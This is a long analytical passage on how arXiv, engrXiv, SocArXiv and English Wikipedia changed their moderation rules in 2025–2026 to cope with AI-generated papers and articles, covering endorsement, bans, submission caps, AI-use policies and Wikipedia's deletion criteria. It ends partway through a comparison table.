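The chatbot that Ginsparg's son consulted advised him to register with an institutional email address, which at the time was usually enough for automatic endorsement. Since 21 January 2026, an institutional address alone has not been enough. Jones (2026) reports in *Science* that people posting in a field for the first time now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. Mathematicians can still qualify automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page.

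Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. He said that AI had generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions.

Language models don't make endorsement much easier to get, because a model can write a paper but can't supply a colleague who will vouch for its author. But the difficulty of getting endorsed depends more on whom a person knows than on how good their work is. A weak student in a large laboratory can ask a supervisor, while a capable researcher with no university has to write to strangers. arXiv suggests finding related papers and checking which of their authors can endorse, but it asks people not to email large numbers of them or to write to the same one repeatedly. A stranger who gets such an email gains nothing by answering it, and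 now has more reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote the attached paper.

In January 2026 an independent researcher objected to the endorsement rule in an exchange with arXiv's support staff, which the researcher published in April as *Open Letter* (2026). The letter describes the rule's effect as "structural disparate impact", meaning that a rule that looks neutral falls much harder on some groups than on others. The researcher proposed that arXiv hold an unendorsed paper until someone inside the organisation had reviewed it. They also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. According to the letter, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and didn't address the substance.

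That is one side's account of one case, but arXiv has publicly defended the system in general. It says that endorsement shows that contributors belong to the scientific community at far lower cost than peer review. It accepts that the system may be imperfect, but says that people who can't get an endorsement may post papers on their own websites or send them to journals. They can, but a website is hardly equivalent in fields where researchers read arXiv every morning and journals months later.

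The researcher's proposal would also take a lot of moderators' time, because they would have to review unendorsed papers, the group with the lowest share of good submissions. Reviewing only a fixed number of these papers each month would make the workload predictable and still let some outsiders in on the merits of their work.

Another arXiv rule from the same winter requires an English version of any paper in another language, which can also keep people out. Physics Today reported that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, a record for arXiv according to its administrators. Wijers said the two deciding reasons were that moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read and that papers in English reach more people.

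Endorsement does not screen established authors. Someone who published a sound paper in 2019 can submit machine-written ones in 2026 without a new endorsement.

### The one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty that applies to established authors too, 404 Media reported. arXiv bans authors for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. Dietterich wrote that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples were references to papers that don't exist and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary or a note that the data in a table is illustrative and needs replacing with real numbers.

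Under this standard, moderators don't have to estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote something. A chatbot's note in a results table has no innocent explanation. Faulty references are slightly less clear-cut, because people got titles and dates wrong long before language models, so a moderator has to check whether the reference is to a real paper.

According to The Next Web, a moderator who finds such evidence passes it to the section's chair, who must confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban, and the author can appeal. In ordinary disputes, section chairs review the procedure but seldom override a moderator's judgment of content. This arrangement suits the ban reasonably well, because a chair or an author can check whether a cited paper exists without knowing the field.

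Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv finds suspect papers by running a detection algorithm over submissions and through readers' complaints about papers it has already released. arXiv normally holds all authors jointly responsible, provided they all agreed to be listed. It treats adding someone's name without their knowledge as serious misconduct and would generally refer the case to the institutions concerned. It wouldn't suspend thousands of physicists over one paper from a large collaboration, but would leave the collaboration to find and discipline the member who posted it. Sigurðsson said this had come up several times, and that outsiders had even listed a collaboration as an author without telling it.

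arXiv's officials have described what happens after the year in different terms. Dietterich wrote that later submissions must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, and mentioned no end to the requirement. Two months later Sigurðsson said that authors can ask for reinstatement, that arXiv will require peer review "in a number of cases", and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers. For a doctoral student in a fast-moving field, the difference between three papers and all future papers is enormous. The softer version is the later one and comes from the scientific director, so it is probably the better guide to practice.

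Sigurðsson, quoted on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, wrote that arXiv wanted a penalty beyond refusal largely to stop beginners and bad actors from "trying repeatedly", and that outsiders don't see the worst of what arXiv rejects. A single-strike penalty is most likely to catch people who submit often. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless author leaves provable evidence in one paper out of twenty. Someone who submits one paper a year has a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of going a decade without a ban, while someone who submits twenty papers in a few months has only a 36 percent chance of avoiding one.

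An author can avoid the ban without improving the paper. Running a program that looks up every reference and searches the text for a chatbot's stock phrases cuts the one-in-twenty risk to almost nothing.

Two hypothetical papers on image recognition show how the May rule can miss a meaningless submission. The first reports a real improvement after a year of experiments, but in the last hour before submitting, its author had a chatbot fill out the paragraph on related work and didn't check it. One of the eleven papers cited there does not exist. The second paper's author had a model change one setting in a public program and, on a public data set, got a result 0.2 percentage points better than before, which is within the range of chance. The model then wrote twelve fluent pages about it with forty genuine references. Under the May rule, arXiv can ban the first paper's author for a year, but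 it has no evidence against the second's. The second paper contains nothing false, but it has little substance and is arbitrary in the same way as Wechsler's integer sequence. A moderator could still refuse it for lack of significance, but only after reading enough to notice.

A fluent paper can be published even when its reasoning is faulty. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published an article of his based on an original idea from OpenAI's GPT-5, and he also posted the article on arXiv. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, recounts that another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, studied the article and eventually concluded that it was wrong. Oppenheim warned of papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct". Woit called the article "nonsense". One commenter on his blog thought the word harsh, but another defended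 it, arguing that the article claims to show one thing while using a criterion for something else.

Hsu's article appeared before the ban. The ban would not have applied to the faults alleged in that discussion anyway, since they did not include false references or leftover chatbot remarks. A requirement of prior peer review would not have stopped the article either, because it had already passed peer review. arXiv's moderators did nothing wrong by their own standard, since the article was refereeable, and an expert eventually refereed it in public.

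Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). In Inside Higher Ed's version of the story, published two days later as *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026), one of them pointed out that arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their quality. Partial enforcement may still be worthwhile, since frequent submitters can't count on escaping notice every time. 澎湃新闻 reported that in May arXiv banned a group of authors over invented references, but did not say how many. Submissions kept rising through the summer.

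### Two submissions a month

On 1 July 2026 arXiv left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, and became an independent nonprofit. The Next Web expected the move to give arXiv more freedom over moderation policy and a better chance of raising money to deal with poor submissions. On 1 October arXiv introduced its broadest restriction so far, which covers every author in every field.

A person may now submit up to two papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions at any time. The limit on active submissions dates from 2024, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians. The monthly limit applies across all categories and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. New versions of existing papers have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

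Boboris explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, and moderators would restrict the few people who went well beyond it. AI tools have removed that limit. She called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out good practice for authors. Dietterich said a relatively small proportion of authors was submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which delayed other people's work by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). arXiv was seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more dense AI-written papers, and more "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several articles.

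The monthly limit will usually matter more than the older one. Like the OEIS's cap on drafts, the older limit slows only people whose submissions take long to clear. Someone submitting two papers a month would reach it only if each took about six weeks, so it mainly restricts people whose papers moderators have put on hold. Counting rejected papers toward the monthly limit changes authors' incentives more than the number two does. Authors used to lose nothing by submitting a doubtful paper, but now it can use up half of their monthly allowance. Someone with four drafts therefore has a reason to pick the best two, which is work that moderators would otherwise have to do.

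Co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns submitting. The cosmologist who blogs as telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would do this, and the physicist Victor Galitski made the same point to *Nature*, according to 澎湃新闻. Five colleagues who write all their papers together can still submit ten a month. Researchers who work alone don't have this option, so the cap, like endorsement, is hardest on people without a network.

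Some scientists object to arXiv's submission limits. In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi (2026) objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month. She had Claude organise the post from her complaints, then argued with the draft and revised it. She argues that someone working with AI tools and automated experiments can go from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions.

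Her description is accurate, but volunteers' time already limited how quickly arXiv could post papers before October. When more papers arrived than moderators could handle, everyone waited, including people who submit once a year. The cap shifts the burden to frequent submitters, which I think is fairer as long as most of them are sending thin papers. If many are doing what Avasthi describes, arXiv is holding back good work, and it has not published data showing how many of each there are. Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University told *Nature* that two preprints a month already take a great deal of work, so the cap would not hold back research.

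In October, the cap's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 percent more than in September, which also had 22 weekdays. If everyone kept to the cap, at least 21,076 different people submitted something. Growth did slow, since submissions had risen by about a third between July and September, and October might have been higher without the cap. One month is too short to tell, and autumn is a busy season for papers anyway. The total is not evidence that a small group of prolific submitters was behind most of the volume. Dietterich's claim, however, was that they take up most of the moderators' time, which can't be tested with a count of submissions.

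In October the moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day, and nearly 4,000 were waiting for release, according to 澎湃新闻. That backlog is about four days' work. But at 1,000 a day they would have handled only 30,000 papers that month, while over 40,000 arrived, so the queue would have grown by some 10,000. Presumably the daily figure is approximate, or many submissions drop out before a moderator sees them. Sigurðsson conceded that the cap had also slowed the release of some good papers.

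Natalie Khalil, founder of the AI peer-review company Reviewer3, argued in the same report that when arXiv rejects papers, it only leaves other servers to deal with them. She would rather see preprint servers use software to check references and metadata, and to test whether a paper's code reproduces its results. Her company has an interest in that approach, but arXiv is moving in a similar direction. Dietterich said arXiv was testing moderation methods based on language models but was still far from using them. Sigurðsson had told CERN Courier in July that suitable tools exist but are hard to test and build into a live system, because they go out of date quickly as models improve and authors adapt.

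## SocArXiv and engrXiv: small preprint servers under load

arXiv has a paid staff and about 300 volunteer moderators. engrXiv, the preprint server for engineering, has a small volunteer team, and libraries and other institutions support it with contributions of $500 a year. In 2023 it posted about 40 preprints a month, according to engrXiv's year-end update. Its main nuisance was citation spam, meaning papers that took minimal effort to write and cited their own author excessively. The next year it installed software to catch automated submissions and posted around 640 preprints.

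In August 2025 engrXiv reported that submissions had grown within a few months from an average of 60 a month to nearly 200. It had posted 640 preprints in 2024, or about 53 a month. If it was receiving 60 submissions a month then, moderators read about 1.1 papers for every one they posted. Once they began to decline half of submissions, they read two for every one they posted. Their total workload more than tripled, even if each paper took no longer to judge.

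The number of posted preprints still nearly doubled in 2025, to almost 1,200. engrXiv attributes the growth in submissions to both its greater visibility and AI-generated spam, so some of the extra preprints are probably sound papers by new authors. Others are probably spam that the moderators missed. engrXiv pays to host those papers and to issue each one a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a paper easy to cite.

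### Who submits, and what they gain

Many of the new submitters call themselves independent researchers and have no institutional affiliation. engrXiv can't tell whether all of them are real people. The older spam had a clearer motive. Google Scholar indexes the server, so an author could post a batch of self-citing papers to look more influential. engrXiv wrote in August 2025 that this was no longer the motive, but it didn't suggest another.

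Ginsparg offered two explanations for a similar surge at arXiv, which he said came mainly from new submitters. Some are sincere people whom a chatbot has encouraged too much, as Singh reports. Ginsparg's example was a man in the news who spent three weeks certain that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Others pad their CVs with empty surveys or cite one another in loops. SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* (2025) also describes mass-produced AI papers as often intended to inflate citation counts or create fictional identities.

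A sincere author may learn something from a rejection, but someone who only wants a citable paper loses little by submitting a different paper. Moderators can rarely tell from the paper which kind of author wrote it.

Mark Hahnel of Figshare, a research repository under similar pressure, defends sincere submitters. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (2026), he points out that someone who spends a weekend talking to a chatbot and posts a theory may be wrong or unoriginal, but so may anybody else. He also argues that overloaded infrastructure doesn't prove that more publishing is bad. He wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask other people to. This would relieve moderators if authors did it, but a server with a few volunteers can't make them.

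### SocArXiv's identity requirement

The sociologist Philip Cohen founded SocArXiv in 2016 and still directs it. By May 2025 it held 17,000 papers, and its volunteers worked a couple of hours a week. They accepted almost every submission that was scholarly, correctly attributed, in a subject the server covered and in a language they could read, but they did not review the research itself.

SocArXiv runs on the Open Science Framework (OSF), which the nonprofit Center for Open Science operates. In August 2025 the Center stopped accepting papers on its own general preprint server, and in October it extended the suspension indefinitely. The Center's *Update on the Future of OSF Preprints* (2025) cites, among other reasons, rising volumes of AI-generated content and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated papers. SocArXiv and 13 other community-run servers on the platform stayed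 open, and some authors the Center turned away may have gone to them.

In September 2025, SocArXiv stopped accepting papers in the arts and humanities, because much of the junk was in religion, philosophy and language studies and it had no moderators from those fields. It also lacked software to sort papers by subject, so every moderator looked through everything. It now directs humanities authors to another archive, Knowledge Commons.

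The second change was a requirement that the submitting author link a public ORCID profile to their OSF account. ORCID registration is free and gives a researcher a permanent number. Moderators check by hand that the name on the profile matches the name on the paper. SocArXiv bans pseudonyms, but it doesn't require an employer or anyone else to confirm who the author is.

Requiring an ORCID is a much weaker filter than arXiv's endorsement, because anyone with an email address can register for one. Having an ORCID is therefore almost no evidence of a paper's quality. *Open Researcher and Contributor IDs (ORCIDs) with the name ‘ORCID’* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Information Science*, discusses profiles whose holder is supposedly called "ORCID" and describes them in its subtitle as a risk to the registry's integrity. An analysis summarised in the newsletter Rippling Ideas found that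 when institutions make ORCIDs compulsory, the number of profiles rises but the new ones are empty and unused. Moderators can't treat an empty profile as a warning sign, though, since an honest student's first profile is also empty.

The ORCID requirement adds a step for people who submit in bulk under invented names, and it gives moderators a consistent identity to ban. SocArXiv also found that independent scholars sent a disproportionate share of the spam and that many of them had no ORCID. The extra step would have deterred some of them, along with some honest scholars who have no university to explain what an ORCID is.

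### The pause on papers about AI

SocArXiv needed stronger measures within two months, and in November 2025 it stopped accepting papers about AI for 90 days. The pause covered papers that tested AI models, proposed new ones or theorised about the future of AI. SocArXiv made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and, case by case, for empirical social science, such as a study of how AI affects workers in an organisation.

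The pause applied to papers on AI whether or not a machine had written them. A moderator can identify a paper's topic from its abstract in seconds, but deciding whether the text is machine-written and worthless may take many minutes. arXiv's rule on surveys saves time in the same way. But a sociologist who had written a careful theoretical essay on AI by hand had to wait three months, appeal by email or post it elsewhere.

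The pause made some papers quicker to reject, but SocArXiv kept growing. It accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024. In the 30 days to 16 February 2026 it accepted 355 new papers, a rate of about 4,300 a year, and revised versions of 99 others. Some authors revised more than once, so moderators approved 500 uploads in total. If each upload took ten minutes (an invented figure) and each volunteer gave two hours a week, the accepted uploads would have required about ten volunteers. Moderators also had to read the papers they rejected. SocArXiv doesn't count those, but Cohen wrote that the rejection rate had become much higher.

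### A paper that AI mostly wrote

That month Cohen described a submission that SocArXiv would have accepted a few years earlier. He called it "boring, unoriginal, and superficial" and said its review of earlier work was deficient. But it was coherent and relevant to existing research, its statistical models seemed competent, and its citations and quotations appeared to be real, so it met the server's minimal standard.

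The author had attached a disclosure saying that AI tools had written the statistical code, searched the literature, advised on the statistics and drafted almost all of the text. The author claimed to have formulated the question, devised the theoretical framework, chosen the variables and the model, interpreted the results, and verified every data claim, citation and quotation. They had also published their code and offered an audit of how they used AI. SocArXiv therefore could not reject the paper without deciding how much AI use was too much.

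Cohen found the paper difficult to judge because he would probably have accepted most of these uses separately. He had no objection to AI-written code, particularly if the author shared it, or to AI help with literature searches, grammar or translation. The paper combined nearly all of these and added a machine-written first draft. Anyone who accepts AI code and searches but wants to refuse the paper has to explain why drafting is different. One possible reason is that researchers often discover an argument doesn't work by writing it out. Another is that drafting used to limit how many such papers one person could produce.

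He also gave practical reasons to accept the paper. SocArXiv can't verify what authors disclose, and chatbots can read its rules and help people pretend to comply. He argued that people would keep finding new ways around a ban, that a volunteer server couldn't keep up, and that trying would take time away from helping real researchers. He thought bad papers do little harm to good ones because most readers arrive with a link to a specific paper. Accepting a bad paper may therefore be sensible if it is easier than rejecting it.

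This argument, like Munafo's case for leniency at the OEIS, holds only while needless submissions arrive slowly. Cohen conceded that acceptance works only until machine-written papers overwhelm the service.

The arguments for rejection mostly concern what happens after a paper is public. SocArXiv gives each paper a DOI and other marks of scholarly legitimacy without peer review, and its free collection is an attractive source of training text for models that write social science. Accepting many such papers could lead to AI-written research built on earlier AI-written research. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, because SocArXiv rarely lets anyone withdraw an accepted paper.

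Cohen was not persuaded by the broader objection that using these tools is unethical because the models learned from other people's work without attribution. He thinks all knowledge comes from other people and no rule requires scholars to cite everything they have read. He was less comfortable with AI output that takes income from the people who did the original work, as seems to be happening to news organisations.

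SocArXiv's moderators couldn't have accepted the author's offer of an audit without a new procedure, because they have no capacity to question authors before reaching a decision. They had to either trust the author's account or ignore it.

### The policy of March 2026

SocArXiv published its AI policy on 8 March 2026. A five-person subcommittee that included Cohen drafted it. Authors may use AI for translation, copy-editing, dictation, and analysing or coding data. They may also use it for preparatory work such as literature searches if the paper reports original research and they attest that they supervised the tool thoroughly. They must disclose and document all of these uses. SocArXiv can reject a paper for a missing or implausible disclosure.

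It forbids authors to use generated text verbatim, including whole paragraphs and sections. They may not invent data about human subjects, including simulated survey respondents, or present a chatbot conversation as an interview. They also may not submit AI-generated material they haven't fully checked. Some papers are unacceptable whether a person or an AI wrote them, such as superficial "proposed framework" papers and overviews that resemble undergraduate coursework.

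The disclosed paper would fail on one point:

| What the AI did | How the policy treats it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the statistical code | Allowed as machine-assisted analysis |
| Searched the literature | Allowed, since the author reported original research and attested to checking the sources |
| Advised on the statistics | Not mentioned, but close to permitted uses |
| Drafted almost all of the text | Forbidden if the author used the text verbatim |

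SocArXiv would therefore reject the paper unless the author had rewritten the draft until little of the model's wording remained. Acceptance by a journal would not help, because the exception for peer-reviewed work covers the coursework-like overviews and similar papers but not generated text. Moderators could also reject the paper for contributing too little to social science, however the author wrote it.

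The policy works badly for this author, who would lose the paper by being honest. Someone who sent the same paper with a note admitting only to copy-editing would get it accepted unless a moderator became suspicious. There is some evidence that authors do leave AI use out of their disclosures. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, the social scientist Kevin Munger (2026) writes that in two months he received three papers to review from reputable journals that require an AI disclosure, and judged all three to be substantially machine-written. The disclosures were missing or incomplete, he reports, and none of the editors would act on that. Three papers are a small sample, and he identified them by his own reading. If SocArXiv followed his advice to reject bad papers for being bad, it would not have to rely on authors' disclosures, but its moderators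 would have to read closely enough to judge quality, which the server was designed to avoid.

SocArXiv chose not to rely on software to find machine-written text. Cohen wrote that its moderators insist on human judgment and "will not defer to automated systems" or join a technological arms race. Its host, OSF, moderated for spam but had no AI detection, according to the Center for Open Science's *Evaluating AI Impact on Open Research Infrastructure*. A detector would not have helped moderators decide on the disclosed paper, since everyone already knew that a machine wrote it. The policy leaves room for a machine to help assess a paper, provided that moderators make the decision.

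The moderators work from a list of red flags. Some are matters of format, such as many short sections, bullet points and numbered paragraphs, which an author can remove by asking the model for continuous prose. SocArXiv expects this, and notes that models will probably learn its rules during training and produce papers that follow them exactly. Red flags in the content, such as untestable claims or long descriptions of methods and data with no research output, are harder to disguise. Moderators may put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to papers that look more human, which means a longer wait for people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

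### Since the policy took effect

SocArXiv had published no results by August 2026, so it isn't known whether rejections, waiting times or the moderators' workload have changed. The number of accepted papers would not be enough to tell, because it could fall if moderators are stopping more generated papers or if honest authors are staying away.

engrXiv has since taken over most of the policy, with small changes for its field. In engrXiv's *AI Policy* the ban on fake data no longer mentions simulated samples, presumably because engineers simulate things for good reasons, and papers strictly about AI need a real connection to engineering. The new rules sit a little awkwardly beside engrXiv's *About the Server* page, which welcomes all types of manuscript, including hypotheses and systematic reviews. The server warned in 2025 that closer scrutiny would delay some legitimate work and that it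 might ask independent researchers for further proof of identity. It was reluctant to do so, because it doesn't believe that good engineering research happens only in universities.

engrXiv was still short of people in September 2026, when it advertised for volunteers who could check submissions against its rules, preferably every week. Applicants need a bachelor's degree in engineering or equivalent experience, according to engrXiv's *Call for Volunteer Moderators* (2026), while arXiv's moderators normally have a doctorate. The lower bar makes sense for checking scope and completeness, but a recent graduate will find it harder to recognise a fluent engineering paper that makes no sense.

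bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, had not yet had a comparable flood in October 2026, although AI-assisted submissions were increasing, according to openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026). One possible reason is that a typical biology paper reports laboratory or patient data, which is harder to fake than an essay. SocArXiv's experience with philosophy and religion, where papers need no data, is consistent with this explanation.

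## Wikipedia: from deletion debates to presumptive removal

SocArXiv's moderators must decide before a paper goes public because they can seldom take it back afterwards. Wikipedia's editors can remove almost anything at any time, but readers may see it first. Removing a paragraph takes seconds, but checking whether it should be removed takes longer, especially when the text is fluent and machine-generated. Between August 2025 and August 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a series of rules that moved most of this checking from the people who remove text to the people who add it.

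### Reverting, drafts and deletion

Any editor can revert a change, restoring the previous version of the page. New contributors often begin with a draft, which a volunteer reviewer has to approve before it becomes an article, so this part of Wikipedia works much like a preprint server.

Deleting a whole page takes more care because only administrators, experienced editors to whom other editors have given extra powers, can undo it. Normally, editors must reach a consensus in a seven-day public discussion (heise online, *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*). A shorter route, proposed deletion, is for pages whose deletion nobody is likely to mind. An editor puts a notice on the page, and an administrator deletes the page if the notice stays up for a week. Anyone, including the author, can stop this by removing the notice, and editors can't use the route on that page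 again.

An administrator can delete a page at once only if it meets one of Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion. Under this policy, the criteria apply only to pages with no practical chance of surviving a discussion.

Wikipedia also expects whoever adds a claim to cite a published source for it. Anyone who then doubts the claim has to find the source and read it. This division of labour was reasonable when a citation usually meant that somebody had opened the paper. An LLM can add a citation to every sentence with no effort from the editor, but checking each one takes as much work as before.

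### Neither nonsense nor a hoax

Two of the older speedy deletion criteria are narrower than they might seem when applied to worthless machine text. Criterion G1 covers only "patent nonsense", meaning text that nobody can make sense of. Wikipedia's field guide to proper speedy deletion excludes clumsy prose that still conveys meaning, including prose by people with limited English, and absurd claims in clear sentences, such as that John Doe rides a pink elephant to North Korea every day. Criterion G3 covers vandalism and blatant hoaxes, and a hoax is blatant only if a reader can see through it without much research.

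Fluent machine text is seldom incomprehensible, and its errors are seldom blatant. For example, the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained AI-written paragraphs that cited real German and French papers. Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who have worked together since 2023 to find and repair machine-written text, looked up both papers and found that they were off-topic. The French one was about an unrelated genus of crabs. Neither criterion applied, because the beetle and the papers exist and the sentences were readable. Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content* reports that editors repaired the article but deleted another whose sources were fake.

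Sources that exist but don't support the text have since become the main worry. At a panel in September 2026, Sage Ross, a longtime editor who is chief technology officer of the training nonprofit Wiki Education, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. He said AI "usually completely breaks down" when tying a particular claim to a particular source. Another panellist, the art historian Oliver Wunsch, said he had always found some failure of this kind in student work that Wiki Education's detector flagged. Both remarks come from Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Wunsch looked only at text that the software had flagged, so he could not have noticed well-sourced machine-written text that it missed.

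A hypothetical article helps show what each new rule changed. In May 2025, someone has an LLM write about a rare beetle. The article has 30 sentences, each citing a real paper on beetles of the same family, but none of the papers contains the claim it is cited for. The same account publishes 39 more articles like it. The LLM might have needed two minutes to write each one. If finding a paper and reading the relevant part takes ten minutes, checking one article takes five hours and checking all 40 takes 200 hours.

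That May, an editor suspicious of the beetle article had few good options. The article didn't meet the criteria for speedy deletion, and its author could remove a proposed-deletion notice. Editors in a seven-day discussion would probably have kept it, because they mostly judge whether the subject deserves an article, and a recognised species usually does. The suspicious editor could then spend five hours on the sources or leave the text alone.

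### Speedy deletion for unreviewed machine text

Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of AI Cleanup, told 404 Media that most editors opposed AI content but disagreed about how to deal with it, and that early proposals for a general AI policy failed. The community had more success with narrow rules on images, drafts and discussion comments. In August 2025 it added a speedy deletion criterion, G15, for "LLM-generated pages without human review".

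The argument for speedy deletion was that people could generate bogus articles faster than editors could delete them, a concern quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, a news article from that month, reported that one draft reviewer had complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

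G15 sets a high bar. It covers pages that could only plausibly have come from an LLM and that no person can have reasonably reviewed, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. In its original form, administrators could act on any of these signs:

- words that a chatbot meant for its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a remark about when its training ended
- references to things that don't exist
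- references that make no sense in context, such as research on beetles in a computer science article

Most of the examples in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* are quick to test. Editors can check whether a DOI leads to the cited paper. The last digit of a book's ISBN is a checksum, so a number made up at random fails nine times in ten. Stylistic signs, such as too many dashes or "moreover" in every paragraph, may support a case but can't be the only ground for deletion. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists them and warns editors against merely tidying them up, because that hides the evidence of deeper problems.

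Someone deleting a page under G15 has to show that nobody checked it, but not that any particular sentence is false. The deletion removes the whole page, including anything in it that is correct. Dietterich justified arXiv's ban in much the same way.

Like arXiv's ban, G15 catches only AI text that shows obvious signs of its origin. If the invented beetle article cited a paper on crabs, an administrator could delete it once someone opened the link. But the papers it cites are all about beetles of the right family, and it contains no leftover chatbot remarks, so G15 doesn't cover it. The criterion also applies only to whole pages. The article containing the AI paragraphs about *Estola albosignata* deserved to exist, so editors still had to remove those paragraphs by hand. Lebleu called speedy deletion a "band-aid" at the time.

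### From new articles to all article text

On 24 November 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs). Its first version consisted almost entirely of the rule that LLMs "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch".

The new rule covered articles drafted by a model even if a person had reviewed them. Under G15 alone, an editor could let a model draft an article and then check every line without doing anything wrong. After November this broke a guideline, although other editors would struggle to notice. The rule still allowed someone to paste ten unchecked, model-written paragraphs into an existing article.

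By early 2026, more and more of the reports that reached administrators concerned LLMs, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March, editors voted 40 to 2 to extend the November prohibition to all article content (Library Learning Space, 2026). Many had seen the November version as a placeholder, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). The German-language Wikipedia had passed its own ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reported.

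The March version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using an LLM to generate or rewrite article content, on the ground that such text "often violates" core content policies. The ban also covers machine-written sentences that are accurate and well sourced. Editors accepted the loss of such sentences to avoid arguing about each case.

The guideline has two exceptions:

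- Editors may ask an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. They have to be careful, because a model can change a sentence's meaning so that its source no longer supports it.
- Editors may use an LLM to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, if they review the result and know both languages well enough to spot mistakes.

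It is unclear how much polishing the first exception allows. On 23 March Adair quoted the rule as permitting "refinements", while four days later Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it as permitting "basic copyedits". The first wording would probably allow a non-native speaker to have a model smooth out a paragraph, but the second might not.

The conditions on translation respond to damage that had already occurred. An organisation called OKA paid contractors, mostly in poorer countries, to translate articles, and told them to copy text into popular LLMs. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes the editors' investigation. OKA also told contractors to check the model's suggestions before changing any content, but errors still got through. How well a rule requiring human review works therefore depends heavily on how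 much time reviewers have and what they are paid for.

Under the March rule, an editor who wants to remove the invented beetle article no longer has to prove that its sentences are wrong, only that an LLM wrote them. But the best evidence may still come from checking the sources, since a person who had read ten papers wouldn't misreport all of them. The editor might check six sentences in an hour, find that the sources support none of them, and cut the article to a line giving the beetle's name and family. That takes one hour instead of five, but doing the same for all 40 articles would still take 40 hours of reading.

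### Presumptive removal

In May 2026, Wikipedia editors added "persistent usage of large language models" to the common reasons for blocking someone from editing, according to an administrators' newsletter copied on *User talk:ZLEA*. A block stops someone from adding new articles but doesn't remove their existing ones. By June, editors had adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which deals with the existing articles.

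Editors can use presumptive removal on the past work of someone who is blocked for AI use, has become inactive, or admits to using AI and agrees to a clean-up. They can also use it in other cases if they agree to do so on a public noticeboard. A blocked person must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal can be pending. The work must also match, in timing and pattern, edits that are very likely machine-generated. Edits from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, are very unlikely to be machine-generated, so investigators have to work out when the person began using a model.

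When a case meets these conditions, any editor may revert the person's changes to existing articles without reviewing them. If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, an editor can put up a special deletion notice. After five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the conditions and deletes the article. Editors can repeat this process on the same article, which ordinary proposed deletion doesn't allow. Whoever removes text should link to the discussion that justifies the removal and invite others to restore the text.

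Anyone can restore the text, but they then become responsible for it. They have to check that the sources are reliable and support all of the content, rewrite whatever needs it, and persuade any editors who object. The same applies to an article that an administrator has already deleted. Someone who repeatedly restores bad text can expect sanctions.

In the invented case, editors still need evidence against the author. Suppose somebody spends 15 hours reading all the sources for three of the 40 articles and posts the results on the noticeboard. Administrators block the account, and nobody appeals. A week later an editor spends 80 minutes tagging all 40 articles, at two minutes each. The whole process takes volunteers a little over 16 hours, compared with 200 hours to check every article. A beetle enthusiast who wants one of the articles back can spend five hours checking it, or write three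 sentences from a reference book.

The table shows what each rule demands of someone who wants the invented article gone.

| Rule | What the remover has to show | Who reads the cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion discussion | That the beetle doesn't deserve an article | Nobody has to, and the article probably stays |
| G15, August 2025 | An unmistakable sign of unreviewed machine text | Nobody has to, but this article has no such sign |
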